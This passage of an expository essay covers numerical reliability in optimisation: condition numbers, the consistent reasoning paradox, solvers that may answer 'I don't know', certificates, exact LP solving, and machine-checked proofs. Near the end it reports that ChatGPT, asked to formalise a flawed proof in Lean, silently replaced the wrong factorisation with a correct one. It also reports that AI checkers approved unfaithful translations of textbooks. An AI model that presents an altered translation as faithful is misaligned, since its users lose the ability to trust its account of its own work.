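The inputs that differ from an input with such a condition number by less than $2^{-k-1}$ do not all have the same support set. But any two of them differ by less than $2^{-k}$, so the program may receive the same numbers for both. A program that is correct whenever its data are exact can therefore fail on almost every input in this region, depending on which approximation it receives. A different program could, for example, always return {2} in the region, but it would still fail on some open set of inputs.

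For numbers near 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, failure becomes unavoidable at a condition number of about $10^{16}$, far above the 20,000 at which MATLAB's lasso failed.

To find out how often large condition numbers occur, Bastounis and colleagues return to random data with one measurement and $N$ features. The smallest change that produces a tie is half the gap between the two largest entries, so the condition number is roughly two divided by this gap. The exponential distribution has no memory: however large the second-largest entry is, the amount by which the largest exceeds it is again exponential with mean 1. For $t<|y|$, this gives

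$$P\big(\mathcal C>1/t\big)=P(\text{gap}<2t)\to1-e^{-2t}$$

as $N$ grows, and $N$ has dropped out of the limit. For larger $t$ the limit is 1, because changing $y$ to zero removes every feature.

Normal data thin out faster at the upper end, so the condition number grows like $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Uniform data crowd together below a fixed maximum, and the condition number grows in proportion to $N$. For $y=1$, the limiting formulas give these median values.

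| Distribution of entries | $N=100$ | $N=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.01 | 880 | 1,240 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 290 | 29,000 |

For large $N$, MATLAB's success rates fell in this order, although all these values are far below $10^{16}$, where fixed precision makes failure unavoidable.

With enough measurements, random data can also be favourable. Suppose that $s$ of the $N$ features are relevant, that the entries of the $m\times N$ matrix are independent standard normal numbers, and that there is no noise. The program designed in the first part then finds exactly the relevant features with a probability of at least $1-C_1N^{-C_2}$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. The main requirement is that

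$$m>12\,(1+\epsilon)\,s\ln(N-s)$$

for some $\epsilon$ between $8\sqrt{s/m}$ and 1/2. The penalty must also be neither too small nor too large relative to the smallest true coefficient. In the unlucky cases a fixed-precision version of the program returns nothing, so it still never gives a wrong answer.

This works because independent normal features rarely resemble each other closely. An earlier theorem established when the exact Lasso minimiser selects the right features in this setting, with 2 in place of 12 in the requirement. Bastounis and colleagues show that a somewhat stronger assumption rules out numerical errors too. The number of digits the program needs grows only with the logarithms of $N$ and the size of the true coefficients.

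The theorem covers only large studies. Since $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, $m$ must exceed $256s$. It also assumes that $s$ exceeds $\ln(N/2)$ and that $m$ is less than a ninth of $N$. The smallest study that meets these conditions has 10 relevant features among more than 23,000, with over 2,500 measurements of each.

Real features are also correlated. A more general version of the theorem allows for correlation and noise, but it requires that the relevant features do not predict any irrelevant one too well. In the best linear prediction of each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. An irrelevant gene whose activity follows 0.6 times that of one relevant gene plus 0.6 times that of another violates this condition.

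### Why basis pursuit usually works

In imaging, an approximate answer is still useful, which makes guarantees easier to obtain. They depend on the measurement matrix. For a vector $v$ and a set $S$ of positions, let $v_S$ be the vector that keeps the entries of $v$ in $S$ and has zeros elsewhere. A matrix $A$ has the robust nullspace property of order $s$ if there are positive numbers $\rho<1$ and $\tau$ such that

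$$\tau\,\|Av\|_2\ \ge\ \|v_S\|_2-\frac{\rho}{\sqrt s}\,\|v-v_S\|_1$$

for every $v$ and every $S$ with at most $s$ positions.

Suppose two pictures differ in at most $s$ positions. Let $v$ be their difference and $S$ the set of those positions. Then $v_S=v$, and the inequality reduces to $\|v\|_2\le\tau\|Av\|_2$, so if their measurements nearly agree, the pictures do too. The term with $\rho$ extends this to differences spread thinly over many positions.

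In the paper on Smale's problem, Bastounis and colleagues consider measurements of a picture with at most $s$ non-zero entries, taken with a matrix that has this property. Let $\delta$ be the tolerance within which basis pursuit has to fit the measurements. They prove that the best accuracy $\epsilon_0$ that an algorithm can guarantee for the minimiser satisfies

$$\tfrac12\,\delta\ \le\ \epsilon_0\ \le\ \frac{16\,\tau}{1-\rho}\,\delta.$$

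No algorithm can guarantee an error below the lower bound, however long it runs, but a polynomial-time algorithm achieves the upper bound. The lower bound holds even for noiseless measurements, because the tolerance itself allows near-ties between minimisers. However, all the competing points lie within a multiple of $\delta$ of one another, and the exact minimiser can be that far from the true picture, so users lose little if a program picks the wrong point.

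The theorem assumes that $\rho$ exceeds 1/3 and $\tau$ exceeds 10, so the constant in the upper bound is above 240. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the tolerance would have to be below about 0.00004. Typical errors may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

If $\delta=0$ and the measurements are exact, an algorithm can find the minimiser to any number of digits in polynomial time. This includes the imaging problems whose condition number is infinite because inputs with ties lie arbitrarily close. Some of these problems use matrices common in microscopy and lensless cameras. The theorem about open sets does not apply, because the nearby inputs with ties do not come from a picture with few non-zero entries, so the algorithm may assume that they never occur. If an input violates this assumption, for instance because the picture has too much detail, the guarantee no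 longer applies and the output could be wrong without warning.

### One problem, many phrasings

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, extend this theory to questions stated in words. They call a system consistent if it answers a question correctly however someone phrases it. They use "AI" to mean any computer program, so their theorems apply to both linprog and chatbots.

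Their example is a patient who receives two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ units of a drug per second. The total dose must be 1, and the total time should be as short as possible:

$$\min_x\ x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1,\quad x_1,x_2\ge0.$$

If $a_1=1/10$ and $a_2=1/2$, the best choice is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time. This is the two-corner linear program in another form.

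A person can write the number 1/10 as "1 divided by 10" or as a computer program that, given any whole number $n$, returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of 1/10. The theorem depends on numbers written the second way. The solver receives the program's text, so it can analyze the code as well as run it. This gives it more information than it has in the inexact-input model.

Bastounis and colleagues study collections of such problems in which only one problem is a tie, although there are infinitely many ways to phrase it. For any choice of one phrasing per problem, there is a program that answers all the chosen questions correctly. The program stores the chosen phrasing of the tie and its answer. If a question matches the stored text, the program returns that answer. Otherwise it computes digits of $a_1$ and $a_2$ until it can determine which is larger. If someone phrases the tie differently, the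 program runs forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.

A program that accepts every phrasing of a question and must always answer is wrong on infinitely many questions, even if an error of up to 0.1 counts as correct. This result, called the consistent reasoning paradox, also holds for basis pursuit and the Lasso.

A question that defeats a given solver can be built from the solver's own code. Let $a_2=1/2$, and describe $a_1$ by a program that works as follows. To give $a_1$ to within $2^{-n}$, it runs the solver for $n$ steps on the very question that contains this description. (Programs can refer to their own text in this way.) There are three possible results:

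- If the solver has not yet answered, the program returns 1/2.
- If the solver chose the second treatment at some step $t\le n$, the program returns $1/2+2^{-t}$, which makes the first treatment faster.
- If the solver gave any other answer at step $t\le n$, the program returns $1/2-2^{-t}$, which makes the second treatment faster.

All these outputs are valid approximations to a single number, because $1/2$ is within $2^{-n}$ of that number as long as $n<t$. The solver always returns an answer eventually, but the answer is wrong.

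Since such a question contains the solver's code, it is slightly longer than the solver. Bastounis and colleagues show that the extra length is at most 3,300 characters in the MATLAB language, plus about one character for each tenfold increase in the number of such questions. The solver therefore fails on a trillion different questions that are each at most 3,312 characters longer than it is. If questions can have at most $L$ characters, there are finitely many, so a program could store all the answers. The bound implies only that a program that makes no errors on these questions must have at least about $L-3{,}300$ characters.

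### Checking, explaining and giving up

A second program that checks the first cannot remove these errors. The exit-flag theorem also applies to questions with many phrasings, so every checker that always halts is wrong infinitely often, even if it also receives a correct solution.

Randomness does not help a checker that lacks such a solution. Suppose a randomised checker gives the right verdict with probability above 1/2 on every question in some collection. A program without randomness can simulate the checker on all possible sequences of coin flips, in order of length, until more than half of the total probability supports one verdict. The simulation always reaches this point, and that verdict must be right. The randomised checker can thus be turned into one that is always right on that collection. No always-right checker exists for the whole collection, so no randomised checker can be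 right with probability above 1/2 on every question in it.

The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues requires a checker to succeed on the worst question, and it measures probability over the checker's coin flips on one fixed question. A checker that fails this requirement could still be right about 99.9% of the questions people ask. Their conclusion that an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers is therefore misleading outside that setting.

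A correct answer may still have no proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Suppose $a_1$ is given by a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. The program returns 1/2 as long as it has found none, and a slightly larger number if it finds one at some step. Suppose also that $a_2$ is again 1/2 and a solver chooses the second treatment. If ZFC has no contradictions, the rates are equal and the answer is correct. But proving it correct would also prove that ZFC has no contradictions, and Gödel showed that no such proof exists in ZFC unless ZFC is contradictory. Bastounis and colleagues prove that every collection they study contains a question with a correct but unprovable answer of this kind.

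The solution is to let the program give up. Given a question and a time budget of $M$ minutes, it computes digits of $a_1$ and $a_2$. If the digits show within $M$ minutes which rate is higher, the program returns the answer with a proof. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". It is never wrong, and it can answer any question except a tie, given a large enough budget. Adding a timer to the Lasso program makes it a program of the same type. The three quantities from its last round could then also show the user the source of the difficulty, such as a rejected gene that almost qualified.

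Bastounis and colleagues define an "I don't know" function to describe how much such a program can do. It equals 1 for a question that the program answers under some budget, and 0 for one that it never answers. A user can confirm a value of 1 by waiting for the answer, but no amount of waiting proves that the value is 0. The program therefore needs a budget, because without one it would have to recognise every phrasing of the tie in finite time, which no program can do.

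More generally, suppose a designer specifies in advance a list of questions for a program to answer. A program that never errs and answers exactly those questions, given a sufficient budget, exists under two conditions. Some procedure must confirm in finite time that a question is on the list when it is, and some algorithm must answer every question on the list correctly. The procedure need not confirm that a question is off the list.

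Such one-sided certainty was enough for the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, as Bastounis and colleagues explain in the paper on Smale's problem. The proof required deciding, for more than 50,000 linear programs with inexact data, whether some feasible point has an objective value no greater than a given bound. No computer program can confirm every "yes" to such questions, because the smallest value may equal the bound exactly. In the proof, each linear program had a feasible point with a value strictly below the bound, which a computer program can confirm by reading enough digits of the data.

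### From the theorem to human-like intelligence

Bastounis and colleagues draw a far broader conclusion, that a machine with human-like intelligence must also have human-like fallibility. They argue that an artificial general intelligence, a system on a par with people, must pass Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. Because people answer a question consistently when it is reworded, the machine must do so too. The theorem then implies that a machine that always answers will make infinitely many errors.

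The argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary rewording to the phrasings in the theorem. As evidence that people reason consistently, the paper gives two versions of a question about who is taller, Lisa at 179 cm or John at 178 cm, and anyone can see that both have the same answer. The questions on which the machine fails instead describe a number by a program that runs the machine's own code, and people cannot answer all questions of that kind either. A person who could not answer would say "I don't know", and a machine that did the same would not reveal itself as a machine in Turing's test. The paper accepts that people avoid the paradox this way, so its result rules out only a machine that must answer every question.

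The paradox also depends on contrasting the general program with a specialised one that is always right when each problem has one phrasing. The specialised program can handle the tie by recognising a single stored text, without analysing the tie any better than the general program does.

Another difficulty is that a failure question for a large system could be extremely long. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a system on a par with people can't set a maximum length for questions. They point out that a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of the string 00…01 however long it is. But this requires reading only the end of the string, so it doesn't show that a person could work through billions of characters of code and get the answer right. They add that a failure question needs to include only the code that handles arithmetic, which may be short. This is plausible for a system with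 a separate arithmetic module, but a neural network may not have one.

The paper also reports tests of 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They solved one version of the treatment problem, failed on another, and could not reliably check a proposed answer even when given a correct one. These are a few examples from models that have since been replaced, and the questions were not built from the chatbots' own code. The theorem does not predict these errors, and a better model could avoid them without contradicting it.

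A program that must never be wrong on such problems has to be allowed to decline, and this narrower result does not depend on any view of intelligence. Bastounis and colleagues suggest adding their program with a time limit to a chatbot. The chatbot would call the program whenever the user states that a question is of the treatment type. The guarantee would then cover the calculation, provided the chatbot passes on the right numbers.

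## Certificates, exact arithmetic and machine-checked proof

A program that is allowed to decline to answer can still return a wrong answer if its code has a bug. The user does not have to trust the code if the program also returns a certificate, which is extra output that anyone can use to check the answer. Checking is usually much easier than solving, so the checking program can be short enough for people to inspect.

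### Intervals that contain the answer

The simplest certificate is a pair of bounds. Interval arithmetic replaces every number with an interval that contains it. After each operation the computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the new interval contains the true result.

Earlier, the school formula gave zero for the smaller root of $x^2-100.1x+1=0$ in four-digit arithmetic. The same calculation with four-digit intervals goes as follows.

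- The square of 100.1 is 10,020.01, which lies in $[10{,}020,\ 10{,}030]$.
- Subtracting 4 gives $[10{,}016,\ 10{,}026]$, which rounds outwards to $[10{,}010,\ 10{,}030]$.
- The square root lies in $[100.0,\ 100.2]$.
- Subtracting it from 100.1 and halving gives $[-0.05,\ 0.05]$.

The last interval contains the true root, 0.009991, but is too wide to determine even its sign. This width shows that the calculation may be inaccurate, which ordinary arithmetic did not show. The better method first finds that the larger root lies in $[100.0,\ 100.2]$, then takes the reciprocal to find that the smaller root lies in $[0.009980,\ 0.01000]$, which determines it to within about 0.2%.

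Intervals can also be much wider than the real uncertainty, because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, it puts $x-x$ in $[-1,1]$. In a long calculation the widths can grow until the result is useless. Designers of verified solvers therefore often use an ordinary solver to find an approximate answer, and intervals only to check it.

### Bounds from a dual solution

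For linear programs, duality provides a very convenient check. Take the problem

$$\min_x\ x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2x_1+x_2\ge3,\quad x_1+2x_2\ge3,\quad x_1,x_2\ge0.$$

Suppose a solver returns $(1,1)$, which has objective value 2, together with the multipliers 1/3 and 1/3. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives $x_1+x_2\ge2$. No feasible point can have an objective value below 2, so $(1,1)$ is optimal. The check takes a few multiplications and additions, and it works however the solver found the numbers.

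In general, if the constraints are $Ax\ge b$ and $x\ge0$, any multipliers $u\ge0$ with $A^{\top}u\le c$ give

$$\langle c,x\rangle\ \ge\ \langle A^{\top}u,x\rangle\ =\ \langle u,Ax\rangle\ \ge\ \langle b,u\rangle$$

for every feasible $x$. Such multipliers are the feasible points of the dual problem. If a linear program has a minimiser, some choice of multipliers gives a bound equal to the minimum value, so with exact data a perfect certificate always exists.

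Slightly wrong multipliers still give a correct bound. With 0.3333 in place of 1/3, the sum is $0.9999\,(x_1+x_2)\ge1.9998$, so the cost is at least 1.9998. With 0.3334, the sum is $1.0002\,(x_1+x_2)\ge2.0004$. Its coefficients exceed those in the cost, so the general argument no longer applies. But if we know that neither variable exceeds 10, the surplus $0.0002\,(x_1+x_2)$ is at most 0.004, and the cost is at least 1.9964. Interval arithmetic accounts for the rounding in these last steps.

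In *A Comparison of Software Packages for Verified Linear Programming*, Keil tested seven packages from around 2008. One of them, Lurupa, combines duality with intervals in this way. Two others, QSopt_ex and exlp, compute exact fractions. QSopt_ex solved all 102 of the solvable practical problems, which had fewer than 1,500 variables each, and Lurupa solved 99. Lurupa was up to about 100 times slower than the fastest exact program on these problems. On dense random problems with 200 variables, it was almost 100 times faster than its competitors, and it was the only package that solved those with more than 500.

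For five of the practical problems, Lurupa gave no finite upper bound on the minimum value. These were the same five for which Ordóñez and Freund had found that an arbitrarily small change in the data can remove every feasible point. To give an upper bound, Lurupa must prove that some point is feasible, and rounding alone makes that impossible for these problems. Keil counts these results as solutions because the missing bound correctly reflects the problem. Lurupa also accepts intervals as data, so it can handle measurements.

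The comparison also shows why an independent check is useful. Three of the seven packages made errors, although all seven were meant to be rigorous. ICOS reported 12 solvable problems as infeasible. For 14 problems, exlp returned a point that was infeasible or not optimal, and eight of these errors disappeared when Keil switched off exlp's preprocessing. Exact arithmetic had not protected exlp from faults in its code. Keil found the errors by comparing the packages with one another and by using a short program to check each solution against the constraints in exact arithmetic.

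### Exact solutions from an inexact solver

A computer can store fractions as pairs of whole numbers and run the entire simplex method without rounding. This is usually far too slow for large problems, because the fractions grow longer at every step. Gleixner and colleagues instead let an ordinary floating-point solver do nearly all the computation and use exact fractions only to measure its errors.

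Their method, iterative refinement, works like a magnifying glass. Add the constraint $x_1+x_2\ge2+10^{-6}$ to the problem above. A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ may still return $(1,1)$, which violates the new constraint by one millionth. The program computes this violation exactly, moves the origin to $(1,1)$ and enlarges the scale a million times. In the new coordinates the constraints are

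$$2z_1+z_2\ge0,\qquad z_1+2z_2\ge0,\qquad z_1+z_2\ge1,\qquad z_1,z_2\ge-10^6.$$

In the new coordinates, the old answer is $(0,0)$, which violates the third constraint by 1, so the same solver must reject it. The solver might instead return $(-1,2)$, which is $(1-10^{-6},\ 1+2\cdot10^{-6})$ in the original coordinates and satisfies every constraint exactly.

The program enlarges the reduced costs in the same way. At the wrong corner of the two-corner linear program, with $d=2^{-26}$, the reduced cost was about $-1.5\times10^{-8}$, too small for linprog to detect. Multiplying it by $2^{26}$ gives about $-1$, and an ordinary solver would then move to the correct corner.

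Gleixner and colleagues tested the method on 1,202 linear programs with their solver SoPlex. The method reduced the violations to below $10^{-250}$ on all but seven. In one problem with almost a million non-zero coefficients, this took 18 rounds and added 4.2% to the running time. Across 356 problems that took at least two seconds, reducing violations to below $10^{-50}$ added an average of 3% to the running time if the first solve had already found the final basis, and 7% if it had not.

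The same experiment roughly indicates how often rounding makes an ordinary solver's answer wrong. Without refinement, SoPlex returned an exactly optimal basis for 1,024 of the 1,202 problems and a basis that was not optimal for 131, or 11%. It wrongly reported three times that the objective could decrease without limit, and once that no feasible point existed. For one problem, whose coefficients ranged from about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{12}$, it returned a point that violated the constraints by almost 1,000. Most of the other violations were barely above the tolerance of $10^{-9}$, so the 11% includes many errors that few users would care about.

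The answer remains an approximation however many digits refinement adds. *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (Gleixner and Steffy, 2019) describes two ways to make it exact. The program can take the basis, solve the corresponding linear equations in fractions, and check whether the result is optimal. Or it can guess the fractions from their decimal approximations. If an unknown fraction has a denominator of at most $M$, and we know its value to within $1/(2M^2)$, only one fraction fits, and a version of Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly. For example, if the denominator is at most 8 and 0.377 is within 1/128 of the true value, that value must be 3/8. The program checks every guess in exact arithmetic, so a wrong guess only makes it take longer.

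Checking early matters because the theoretical error bound can be far stricter than necessary. Gleixner and Steffy give a linear program with six variables and three constraints for which a standard theorem requires an error of at most about $10^{-169{,}059}$. An error of 1/128 is small enough, because no corner of the feasible region has a coordinate with a denominator above 8.

Within two hours per problem, the method that checks the basis solved 1,191 of the same 1,202 problems, the method that guesses fractions solved 1,189, and QSopt_ex solved 1,163. On 492 harder problems that all three solved, they took an average of 8.5, 24.2 and 15.6 seconds respectively. Most linear programs of this size can therefore be solved exactly in a practical amount of time.

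Integer programs are harder. Some of their variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Solvers usually ignore this requirement at first and then split the problem into branches. For example, to minimise $x$ subject to $2x\ge3$, a solver first finds $x=1.5$ and then tries $x\le1$ and $x\ge2$ separately. The first branch has no solution, because $2x$ would be at most 2, and the second gives $x=2$. Real problems can have millions of branches, and a rounding error in a single bound can make the solver discard the branch with the best solution.

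*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an exact mode in the open-source solver SCIP, which solves integer programs with linear constraints and rational data without tolerances. To save time, it uses floating-point numbers in many places, rounding in the direction that keeps each bound valid. SCIP can also write a certificate file that records how it derived its bounds, so that a separate program can check them.

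### What a certificate can prove

These certificates are consistent with the theorem that no program can compute a perfect exit flag, because exact solvers take the stored fractions to be the true data, and the theorem does not hold for exactly known rational data. Gleixner and Steffy acknowledge that some applications have irrational data, for example from geometry. For such data, their methods can give a very accurate answer but not an exact one.

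A certificate can still prove a bound on the minimum value when the data are inexact. Suppose we know only that $d$ in the two-corner program lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The multiplier $1/(1+\delta)$ is valid for every such $d$, so the minimum value is at least $1/(1+\delta)$. The point $(1,0)$ is always feasible and has objective value 1, so the minimum value is at most 1. These bounds determine the minimum value to within $\delta$, but not which corner attains it.

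If we know instead that $d$ lies between 0.001 and 0.002, a certificate can identify the minimiser too. At the corner $(1,0)$, the reduced cost of $x_2$ is $d$, which is certainly positive, so $(1,0)$ is the only minimiser. This works because the inequality $d>0$ is strict, so a small enough error in the data cannot make it false. If the interval for $d$ includes zero, no certificate for a corner can exist, and the checker has to return "unknown", a value that the exit flag in the theorem could not take.

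### The linear programs in the proof of Kepler's conjecture

The most famous use of such inequalities is the proof of Kepler's conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales led the nearly two-decade effort to prove it, which ended with a computer-assisted proof called Flyspeck.

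Flyspeck had to answer the same type of question for each of its roughly 50,000 linear programs with inexact data. In Bastounis and colleagues' exact formulation, the question is whether some feasible point has an objective value that, truncated to $K$ decimal places, is at most some number $M$. Flyspeck used $K=6$.

No computer program can answer all questions of this type. For every $M\ge0$ and every $K>2$, Bastounis and colleagues construct a class of linear programs with the following properties.

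| Decimals kept | What is possible on this class |
|---|---|
| $K$ | No program always answers correctly, and a randomised one cannot guarantee a success rate above 1/2 |
| $K-1$ | A program always answers correctly, but no limit on its running time holds for every input |
| $K-2$ | A program always answers correctly in polynomial time |

The second row requires that the $K$-th decimal of $M$ is not 9, and the third that the decimal before it is not 9. These conditions are needed because a 9 can make the two questions identical, and then one cannot be easier than the other. For example, if $M=0.129$, a cost cut off after either two or three decimals is at most $M$ exactly when the cost itself is below 0.13.

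With $K$ decimals, it is not even possible to confirm every "yes" without sometimes confirming a false one. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the cost be $x_1$, let $M$ be 1/2, and let the constraints be

$$x_1+x_2=1,\qquad x_1+(1-d)x_2=1,\qquad x_1,x_2\ge0.$$

If $d=0$, the second equation repeats the first. The point $(0,1)$ is feasible and has objective value 0, so the answer is yes. If $d\neq 0$, subtracting the equations gives $x_2=0$, so the only feasible point is $(1,0)$. Its objective value is 1, so the answer is no. A program that outputs yes at $d=0$ does so after reading only finitely many digits of $d$, so it will also wrongly output yes for some tiny non-zero $d$.

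Flyspeck could therefore have failed even though Kepler's conjecture is true. All 50,000 answers could have been yes, but the computer might have read digits forever without confirming them. Or a program guaranteed to finish might have existed but taken, say, $10^{80}$ years.

Neither happened, because every linear program in the proof had a feasible point with an objective value strictly below the bound. The computer could therefore stop once the remaining error was smaller than the gap between that value and the bound.

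Bastounis and colleagues write that replacing "at most $M$" with "less than $M$" in the question always makes a yes confirmable, but the example with two equations shows that the constraints need some slack too. At $d=0$ the objective value is 0, far below 1/2, yet an arbitrarily small error in $d$ removes the feasible point. It is enough, for instance, that the equations are independent and that some feasible point below the bound has only positive entries, because a small correction to that point can then make up for a small error in the data.

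The undecidability of the general problem did not make Hales's proof doubtful, because the theorem applies to a program that must handle a whole class of inputs. Hales needed answers to only one finite list of questions, and each positive answer came with a feasible point that others could check. Bastounis and colleagues mention the Dirac–Schwinger conjecture, on the energy of large atoms, as another result whose proof used computations of a type that is undecidable in general.

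### Machine-checked proofs about software

A proof about a linear programming solver's code could cover every answer the solver gives, while a certificate covers only one. People have long written proofs about code in proof assistants like Rocq, Isabelle and Lean, which are formal languages with a program that checks each step. The difficulties with inexact data do not arise because a formal proof is a finite text that the checker can read exactly.

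The problem with machine-checked proof has been the labour it takes. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for CompCert, which translates C into machine code, took about three person-years, and the proof for the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20. Language models can now do much of this work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that their hallucinations do little harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

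Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind so far. In October 2026 the company and its partner Theorem announced that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

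All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. Each test calls the library through a small program, and Claude turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 such programs, the compiled code exits normally on every input below 64 megabytes. It never crashes, misuses memory or fails an assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). The theorems are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

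These properties did not include numerical accuracy. A linear solver that returns $(0.333,\,-0.165)$ instead of $(1,-1)$ exits normally, as linprog did when it returned the wrong corner. The program in the Patriot battery at Dhahran also kept running, but it looked for the missile in the wrong place.

Another of the project's results does concern what a program computes. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its data format. The article also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

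To prove a numerical solver correct, somebody would first have to decide what the theorem should state. It could reasonably state that the returned point satisfies the optimality conditions to within $10^{-7}$, but linprog's wrong corner also satisfies them to that tolerance. No proof can show that the solver always halts close to a minimiser if the data are inexact and the solver has to accept every linear program. A realistic theorem would state that the solver is right whenever it reports success, and that it may report failure otherwise.

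### A proved theorem and its written proof

A similar gap between what a computer had checked and what people thought it had checked led to a dispute about one of 2026's best-known theorems. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a written proof and a formal one in Lean. Lean accepted the formal proof, so the theorem is true.

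In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis and colleagues find differences between the two versions. One concerns an equation $N\varphi=F$ on a two-dimensional torus, where $N$ takes the derivative in a fixed direction $v$. The written proof bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution $\varphi$ by the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the closest result in Lean needs the first $m+5$.

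The reason lies in how the two proofs add up a series. Both write $F$ as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant times $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation divides the wave by $v\cdot k$, which can cost one power of $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives costs $m$ more. The terms are therefore at most of size

$$|k|^{m}\cdot|k|\cdot|k|^{-(m+4)}=|k|^{-3},$$

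and in two dimensions their sum is finite. The Lean proof uses terms of size $|k|^{-4}$ instead, which takes one more derivative of $F$.

The short calculation is correct, so the written estimate holds. It is stronger than the formal estimate because it assumes less about $F$, but Lean has not checked it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and the extra derivative does not invalidate the theorem, which Lean proved with the weaker estimate.

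Their other example is a bound on the fluid's pressure, where both the formula and the proof differ. The written proof relies on a known theorem at a point where the Lean proof uses a more elementary method, and the resulting bound contains an additional quantity.

Such differences arise easily if the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement, that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$. The proof factorised $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is $-1$ at $x=0$, although $p(0)=1$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who took that acceptance as evidence that the original argument was correct would have been misled.

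It is more serious if the statement itself changes in translation. Suppose a text defines $n$ as the smallest natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers, where zero counts as a natural number. No such number exists, since every natural number $m$ equals $m+0$. In Lean, the usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator can therefore set $n=0$ without any warning from Lean and go on to prove theorems about it. This is much like a solver returning a default value with an exit flag of 1.

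Such mistakes have happened on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Jack McCarthy, a Lean community member quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, examined one of the books and found that none of its target statements had an accurate translation. Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

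How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the proof. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up has to compare the final Lean statement, and the definitions it uses, with the question mathematicians had asked, which is far less work than reading the proof. A mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with four derivatives has to check the written argument, because the formal proof does not contain that estimate. AI can help with the comparison. After Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT where to look, it found each of the two discrepancies in under four minutes, although they still had to confirm them by hand.

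## Whether learned methods are less reliable than classical ones

Researchers have compared classical and learned methods most thoroughly in image reconstruction, where both do the same task from the same measurements. A certificate can prove that a classical solver has minimised a given function, but not that the resulting medical image matches the patient's anatomy, because the function is only a guess about what such images look like. A trained network also relies on a guess, based on examples.

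### What the measurements cannot see

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures an image's Fourier transform, which gives the strengths of the waves that add up to the image. A computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body. Complete measurements take time and, in CT, expose the patient to more radiation, so hospitals want to manage with fewer. If the image $x$ has $N$ pixels and the scanner takes $m<N$ measurements, the task is to recover $x$ from

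$$y=Ax+e,\qquad \|e\|\le\eta,$$

where $e$ is noise. There are fewer equations than unknowns, so some non-zero vectors $v$ satisfy $Av=0$. These vectors form the null space of $A$. Adding one of them to the image changes the image but not the measurements.

Consider an image with four pixels in a row, and a scanner that reports only the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two. Suppose it reports 2 and 0. The image could be $(2,0,0,0)$, $(0,2,0,0)$, $(1,1,0,0)$ or any of infinitely many others, so a method needs an assumption to choose one. Total-variation minimisation, a classical method, assumes that neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, and picks the image with the smallest sum of jumps between them. The jumps in the three candidates add up to 2, 4 and 1, so it returns $(1,1,0,0)$. A network trained on thousands of images with a bright second pixel would probably return $(0,2,0,0)$,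 which fits the measurements equally well.

If a detail barely affects the scanner's measurements, a method can recover it accurately only by being very sensitive to small changes in them. Suppose the scanner gives the second pixel a weight of 0.999 instead of 1. The image $(2,0,0,0)$ then produces a first measurement of 2, and $(0,2,0,0)$ produces 1.998. A method that reconstructs both images correctly must change its output by 2.8 when its input changes by 0.002. If the noise is larger than 0.002, the method is not robust.

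Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, give the general form of this argument. Suppose a method $R$ reconstructs two images $x$ and $x'$ to within $\epsilon$. Then

$$\|R(Ax)-R(Ax')\|\ \ge\ \|x-x'\|-2\epsilon,$$

however close $Ax$ and $Ax'$ are. The inequality applies to classical and learned methods alike. The only way to be stable is to give up on reconstructing one of the two images. Classical sparse methods do this by design, since they aim only at images that have few non-zero coefficients. Most deep-learning methods do nothing to enforce it, and training can push a network towards reconstructing both images.

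### The instability tests of 2020

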